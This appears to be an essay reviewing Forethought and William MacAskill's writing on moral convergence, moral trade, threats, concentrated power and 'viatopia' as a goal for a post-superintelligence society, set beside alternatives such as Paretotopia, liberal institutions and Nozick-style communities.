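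Past moral progress is also weak evidence of future convergence. People raised with modern values will naturally think that values have improved over time. If liberal values spread because they helped industrial economies grow, they could lose that advantage once human labour has no economic value. Many reforms happened because the victims organised and protested. The roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter every day cannot do that, and somebody could design digital minds that never complain.

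Superintelligent advisers could correct our factual mistakes and find arguments we would never think of. But people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, or ignore advice they don't like. Similarly, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after a million years of reflection, you would no longer think they mattered more than a stranger.

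Another hope is that people will become so rich that they run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on doing good. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is only weak evidence against the hope, since some of them plan to leave their money to charity when they die. But some selfish desires have no natural limit, and a person might, for example, want to keep collecting galaxies.

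Forethought's main argument against convergence is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, they may well strike us as alien. People could then learn the truth and not care, or avoid learning it, as some of us avoid hearing how much we ought to give to charity. If there are no such facts, nothing leads people who start with different views to the same conclusions. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences contain the most pleasure, and each would fill a galaxy with something the other thought nearly worthless.

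The second half of the dilemma is more convincing than the first. A moral truth that seems alien now might seem much less alien to people who had followed the reasoning that led to it. The whole argument also matters most on fussy views. An easygoing liberal has no reason to think her neighbours' galaxy is a disaster just because they have slightly different ideas about pleasure.

### A trade that helps both sides

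People with different values can sometimes each get most of what they want. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. Philosophers call this moral trade. Forethought considers it the most likely route to a mostly-great future if only a narrow range of futures would qualify as mostly great.

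In its main example, a majority wants a common-sense utopia and a minority are total utilitarians. Suppose the majority places 99% of its value on what happens in the Milky Way and 1% on everything else, while the utilitarians value all 20 billion reachable galaxies equally. The majority has 90% of the power, so without a deal it would get 90% of every galaxy and the utilitarians would get 10%. Both groups gain from a deal that gives the majority the whole Milky Way and the utilitarians everything else.

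| Group | Value by its own standards without a deal | With the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense majority | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Total utilitarian minority | 0.10 | almost 1 |

Both groups now get a near-best future by their own standards, even though neither has changed its mind about anything.

The deal works because the majority cares so little about distant galaxies. If it valued every galaxy equally, as the utilitarians do, it would lose as much from each galaxy it gave up as they gained. The groups could still benefit if the same resources served both. Suppose hedonists and objective list theorists have equal power, so that dividing everything would give each side 0.5. If they could create people who were both blissful and wise, and whose lives scored 0.8 by each side's standards, they should do that instead. But if bliss and wisdom interfered with each other so much that such lives scored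 only 0.3, they would do better to divide the galaxies.

People with similar values may have less to trade than people with very different ones. Two groups that want to fill the galaxies with worship of different gods can't both do so, but either could make a deal with environmentalists. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a more realistic dispute. Some people think a great future must keep recognisably human values, while others think it must belong to beings radically different from us. The contributor thinks the two sides might be able to compromise by dividing the galaxies, but only if each could bear to know what the other was doing with its share.

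If the correct moral view is linear, trade may not be enough, and much then depends on how many resources its supporters start with. Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would make up about one in 100 of those competing for distant galaxies, and they might still disagree about what was best.

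The timing of a bargain also matters. People who are not yet rich may settle for a comfortable life and let others have the distant galaxies, but once they are rich, they may want the galaxies too. Utilitarians could therefore have to give up much less if they strike a deal early. But an early deal would bind people before they had thought much about what they wanted, so it might lock in a mistake.

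### Threats and concentrated power

Someone who can bargain can also make threats. If Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to torture many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably wish she had never existed. Few people publish research on this subject, because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

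Carrying out even a few threats could ruin a future if bad things count for much more than good ones. Suppose a civilisation spends 99% of its resources on good things and 1% on carrying out threats, and that each unit of bad cancels out 100 units of good. The total is 99 − 100 = −1, slightly worse than extinction. Threats can also do harm when nobody carries them out, because people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of what they have by giving in to them. Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that means considerable sacrifices, but doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that could reliably prevent them, or that such a system would last.

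Concentrated power is dangerous partly because it lowers the chance that anyone in control has the correct moral view and would act on it. Suppose one person in 1,000 fits that description. If ten people chosen at random controlled everything, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 1%. With 10,000 people, it would be over 99.99%. In reality, those who seized power would not be a random sample, and they might be less likely than most people to care about the good.

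Even if everyone has a vote, a system without any way to trade can lose much of what minorities value. For example, most people might find a galaxy of "happiness machines" faintly disgusting and vote to ban it everywhere, although they would have allowed it in exchange for something small.

Forethought argues against responding to all this by seeking as much power as possible to impose one's own values. Suppose people's values never converge and a reader has a billionth of the world's power. Even if she multiplied it by 100, the future would be worth only about a millionth of what it would be worth under her complete control. If a reasonable share of humans, AI systems and aliens would converge, the future is already worth far more, and she could probably do more good by slightly improving everyone's prospects than by seeking power. This is a good argument if convergence has a fair chance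 of happening, but it is much weaker for someone persuaded by the essay's own case against convergence.

### What viatopia means

People who can't yet identify the best future could still try to create conditions in which they are likely to find it or trade their way to it. MacAskill calls a society with such conditions a viatopia, from the Latin for "by way of". Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the newsletter version of his January 2026 essay, defines it as an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will help.

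MacAskill contrasts aiming for viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose a final society and try to build it. Protopians, to use the futurist Kevin Kelly's term, try only to improve on the present by solving the most urgent problems one at a time, much as Popper advised. Protopians risk getting stuck where Gaus described, at a point where every small change would make things worse. People aiming for viatopia have a long-term direction, but the society they are aiming for is an intermediate stage.

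The long reflection is one possible viatopia. MacAskill no longer wants to assume the intermediate stage must be long, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time.

A footnote defines a viatopia more exactly as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible future. That threshold is 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is five to ten times MacAskill's estimate of F.

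The exact definition includes some surprising societies. One with a 60% chance of a future worth 0.9 and a 40% chance of extinction has an expected value of 0.54, so it is a viatopia. A society permanently locked into a future worth 0.5 also qualifies, even though it can never reach a near-best one. An earlier description by MacAskill, quoted in *Why viatopia is important*, would exclude both because it requires very low existential risk and many futures still open.

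For people who don't think value comes in quantities, MacAskill also offers a definition of viatopia as a state with a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of "on track" and would have made a better main definition.

### Societal primary goods and steering

MacAskill describes such a society by borrowing from Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" would benefit a society whatever future its members were aiming for. He suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

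A society could have all of these and still not reach a good future, so he adds conditions that would help it get there. It should keep a wide range of futures possible and encourage people to reflect on their values. Better arguments should tend to win its debates, and its ways of making decisions should help people get what they value. These arrangements should also be hard for anyone to overturn.

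The World State in *Brave New World* shows why the second list matters. It has abundance, peace and very little risk of collapse, so it does well on most of the first list. But it conditions people not to question their values and suppresses new science, so it fails nearly every condition for steering except stability.

MacAskill says both lists are provisional, and he promised later essays on what viatopia would look like in practice. The essays on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page from the following months, up to April 2026, mostly cover specific parts of the problem. Several discuss how countries might jointly develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and what kind of global convention might govern the very rapid progress that could follow. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, MacAskill argued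 that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single actor. This would make the dispersal of power more concrete, though it would still leave out people living outside those democracies.

Another essay, written with Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, is about moral public goods, which many people want for moral reasons but nobody has enough reason to pay for alone. Suppose each of 1,000 people values a dollar spent on protecting digital minds as much as one cent spent on herself. Nobody will donate alone, because she would give up a dollar for something worth a cent to her. But if all of them agree to pay a dollar each, they will raise $1,000, which each of them values at $10. A society that could arrange such agreements would get far more good out of people who are only slightly altruistic, which gives "the ability to gain from trade" a specific and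 useful meaning.

### Can we tell that a society is on track?

The comparison to a teenager's education is slightly misleading. We know education helps because we have watched millions of teenagers grow up, but nobody has watched a civilisation reach a near-best future, so we can't check whether societies with free debate end up at 0.5 or 0.05.

We can still have good reason to think that one society is better placed than another, even if we can't say whether either has reached the threshold. For example, a society that punishes people for pointing out mistakes will probably correct fewer of them than one that doesn't, whatever the mistakes are. Viatopia is therefore more useful as a direction to move in than as a category to sort societies into, and the 50% figure is more precise than anyone's knowledge supports.

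The threshold also depends on one's moral view. On an easygoing view, a peaceful democracy heading for the common-sense utopia in our solar system may already be a viatopia. On a linear view, the same democracy is far from being one unless it is also likely to settle other galaxies and use them well. People with these views could agree to keep both futures open for a while. The first group might reasonably ask why it should accept any risk or delay for the sake of galaxies it doesn't care about, and the trade in the table gives it a reason to do so.

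One reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where humanity should go, so hoping for consensus is itself utopian. The objection is strong against a plan that requires everyone to agree on a destination, but weaker against viatopia, which requires agreement only on some institutions. That agreement is easier to reach, though still difficult, since disputes over institutions can lead to war.

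### Stability against openness

Critics of the long reflection argued that making humanity safe always closes off some options. Viatopia has the same problem to a lesser degree, because institutions that are hard to overturn are partly locked in.

Suppose a simple majority can abolish free debate, and in each generation there is a 1% chance that a majority will want to. Free debate then has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 generations. If abolition required 90% of the vote, and this cut the risk to 0.01% per generation, the chance of survival would rise to about 99%. But the same rule would stop 80% of the population from correcting a serious flaw in how the debates worked.

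One could protect a few rules very strongly and leave everything else easy to change. This would help, but somebody has to choose the protected rules at the beginning, when people know least. The commenter Charbel Raphael, who would like viatopia to become a shared culture, cites the United Nations Charter as a case where countries created common purposes without becoming alike. The Charter also illustrates the risk of choosing protected rules early, because in 1945 it gave five countries a permanent veto that nobody can now remove without the consent of all five.

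Another newsletter reader would keep the future open forever, fearing that a viatopia might one day commit itself to a vision that looks magnificent but is really a narrow and pitiable end state. Permanent openness would guard against that, and it seems wise for most decisions. But people also lose opportunities by never committing. A couple who kept putting off the decision about whether to have children would eventually lose the chance to have them. Some good futures probably also require long projects that people could not restart every time they changed their minds.

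### What the list leaves out

A list of things that everyone supposedly wants can contain a hidden flaw, as Plato's and More's cities did. Advanced technology is the least neutral item on the list, because a community that wants a simple life close to nature may not want more of it, and because technology also gives people new ways to carry out threats. MacAskill could answer that even this community would like protection from asteroids, but it might prefer a somewhat higher risk to living next to a civilisation that could rebuild the planet.

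The list's more serious omission is that it doesn't specify who has these goods. Rawls cared a great deal about how a society distributed its primary goods, but MacAskill's list describes only totals. A society with abundance, peace and excellent debates could fit the list even if ten wise and open-minded rulers held all the real power. *Convergence and Compromise* treats concentrated power and threats as two of the main obstacles to a good future, yet neither list in the January essay names them. MacAskill's earlier description said that many moral points of view should be able to flourish, and he would do well to restore that condition.

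The lists also don't settle who counts as a member of the society. If digital minds can't own anything or take part in the debates, a society might satisfy every condition for its human members and never hear the argument that it is wronging the digital minds. MacAskill has written elsewhere about rights for AI systems, so he is aware of the problem, but someone who used the lists to judge a society could miss it.

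### Would markets and democracy be enough?

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that the familiar institutions of market economies and democratic government are the best approach to the far future. They think that writers who describe a narrow path to a good outcome underestimate liberal societies' record of avoiding similar predicted crises. They find that the standard arguments for markets and democracy would largely still hold after transformative AI and the settlement of space.

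The history of wealth gives this view some support. Forethought points out that hardly anyone has tried to make the whole world rich, yet people who mostly wanted to enrich themselves and their families have made it vastly richer. Markets are also well suited to moral trade, since a vegetarian can pay a shop to make its meat substitutes cheaper without first persuading the shopkeeper to become vegetarian.

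But people notice and want their own wealth, while some other kinds of value may benefit nobody who can pay for them. People may create digital servants because they are useful, even if the servants' lives are bad, but they have no selfish reason to create extra happy people, however good those lives would be. Markets also undersupply moral public goods, as in the example of the 1,000 people with a dollar each. Regulation could correct these failures, but a democracy will regulate only if enough voters care, and democracies have so far done little to protect chickens.

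How strong these objections are depends on how narrow the path is. On an easygoing view, a free and prosperous society with good regulation would probably suffice. On a fussy view, such a society could be wonderful to live in and still miss most of the available value. Even then, a liberal democracy might be the best available starting point, because it lets people argue, trade and remove bad rulers. Goldstein and Salib may therefore favor much the same institutions as MacAskill for the next few decades. They differ more about whether those institutions need a further goal.

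### Paretotopia

The engineer Eric Drexler has a different reason for expecting people to cooperate. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and Drexler's Paretotopia is a future that nearly everyone would regard as a large improvement. As Forethought summarises his case, AI could give everyone vastly more of what they want if they work together, and for most people, getting some of this abundance matters much more than getting a larger share.

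Suppose two countries each have an income of 50, and AI could raise their combined income to 100,000. Each country would gain one point for every tenfold increase in its own income. If they share equally, each gets 50,000 and gains 3 points. A country that seized everything would get 100,000 and gain 3.3 points. If a failed attempt would leave it where it started, trying to seize everything is better than sharing only if the chance of failure is below about 9%.

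The argument fails for anyone who values every extra unit of income equally. A ruler like this would gain twice as much by taking everything as by sharing, so would accept an almost 50% chance of failure. Drexler's claim about most people is probably true, but the exceptions are the people most likely to try to seize power.

Paretotopia also measures success by what people want now. That makes it easier to explain to a government than viatopia, since nobody has to accept that their values might be mistaken. But if everyone's values are mistaken, people could share the abundance fairly and still use it to build a desired dystopia. A Paretotopian deal would be a good way to avoid a war over AI, but people would still need some of MacAskill's steering conditions afterwards.

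### Many communities as a way of finding out

Forethought also revives Nozick's framework as a possible viatopia. In this framework, people may join or leave communities of many kinds but may not impose their own on others. Forethought mentions two similar ideas, Scott Alexander's "Archipelago" and the "morally exploratory world" that MacAskill described in 2022. Nozick offered the framework as the utopia itself, whereas MacAskill hopes that free choice will cause the best societies to prevail over time, so that humanity learns from the experiment.

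Migration is good evidence about which societies are pleasant to live in, but weaker evidence about which are best overall. Suppose one community gives its digital servants decent lives and another works them as hard as it can. The second may have lower prices and attract more immigrants, even though it is worse. Migration could reflect the servants' interests only if they were free to leave too. It would also miss the interests of future people, who can't move to the community that would have created them.

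Distance would make it much harder to protect the right to leave. In September 2026 Forethought published *A nightwatchman on every probe*, on using superintelligent surveillance to prevent anarchy in the galaxy. The title recalls the "night-watchman state", the minimal state that Nozick defended. A system that only stopped attacks and threats would leave communities free to differ, and would deal with one of the main dangers to moral trade. But losing control of a system able to watch every settlement would be terrible.

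Charbel Raphael suggests combining small- or medium-scale trials of ideal societies, a budget for solving urgent problems one by one, and viatopia as a common aim. This seems more sensible than choosing a single framework, because local experiments can't prevent a pandemic and solving urgent problems doesn't reveal a better way to live. The combination still needs a rule for dividing money and attention among its parts, and the lack of such a rule was MacAskill's original complaint about protopia.

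### Beard's existential hope

In *Existential Hope* (2025), SJ Beard, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, rejects striving for utopia and grounds hope in what people can do together. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had used the phrase differently, to mean the chance of an event that greatly raises the expected value of the future. A person could have hope in their sense without doing anything, whereas hope in Beard's sense depends on people acting.

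This approach suits those who agree with Cremer and Kemp that a small group of researchers has had too much influence over what humanity should hope for. People can repair a flood defence together without agreeing about digital minds, and working together may teach them to trust one another enough to settle harder questions later. The approach also gives people a reason to act even if they don't believe a near-best future is likely.

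Shared action is less helpful when people must choose between projects, or when the project itself is mistaken. The 22,000 settlers on Huxley's Cyprus might have avoided their civil war if they had learned to work together, but the officials who designed the World State's nurseries may also have worked together very well. People still have to ask what their work is for, and those who have been through a flood together may be better able to argue about it without going to war.
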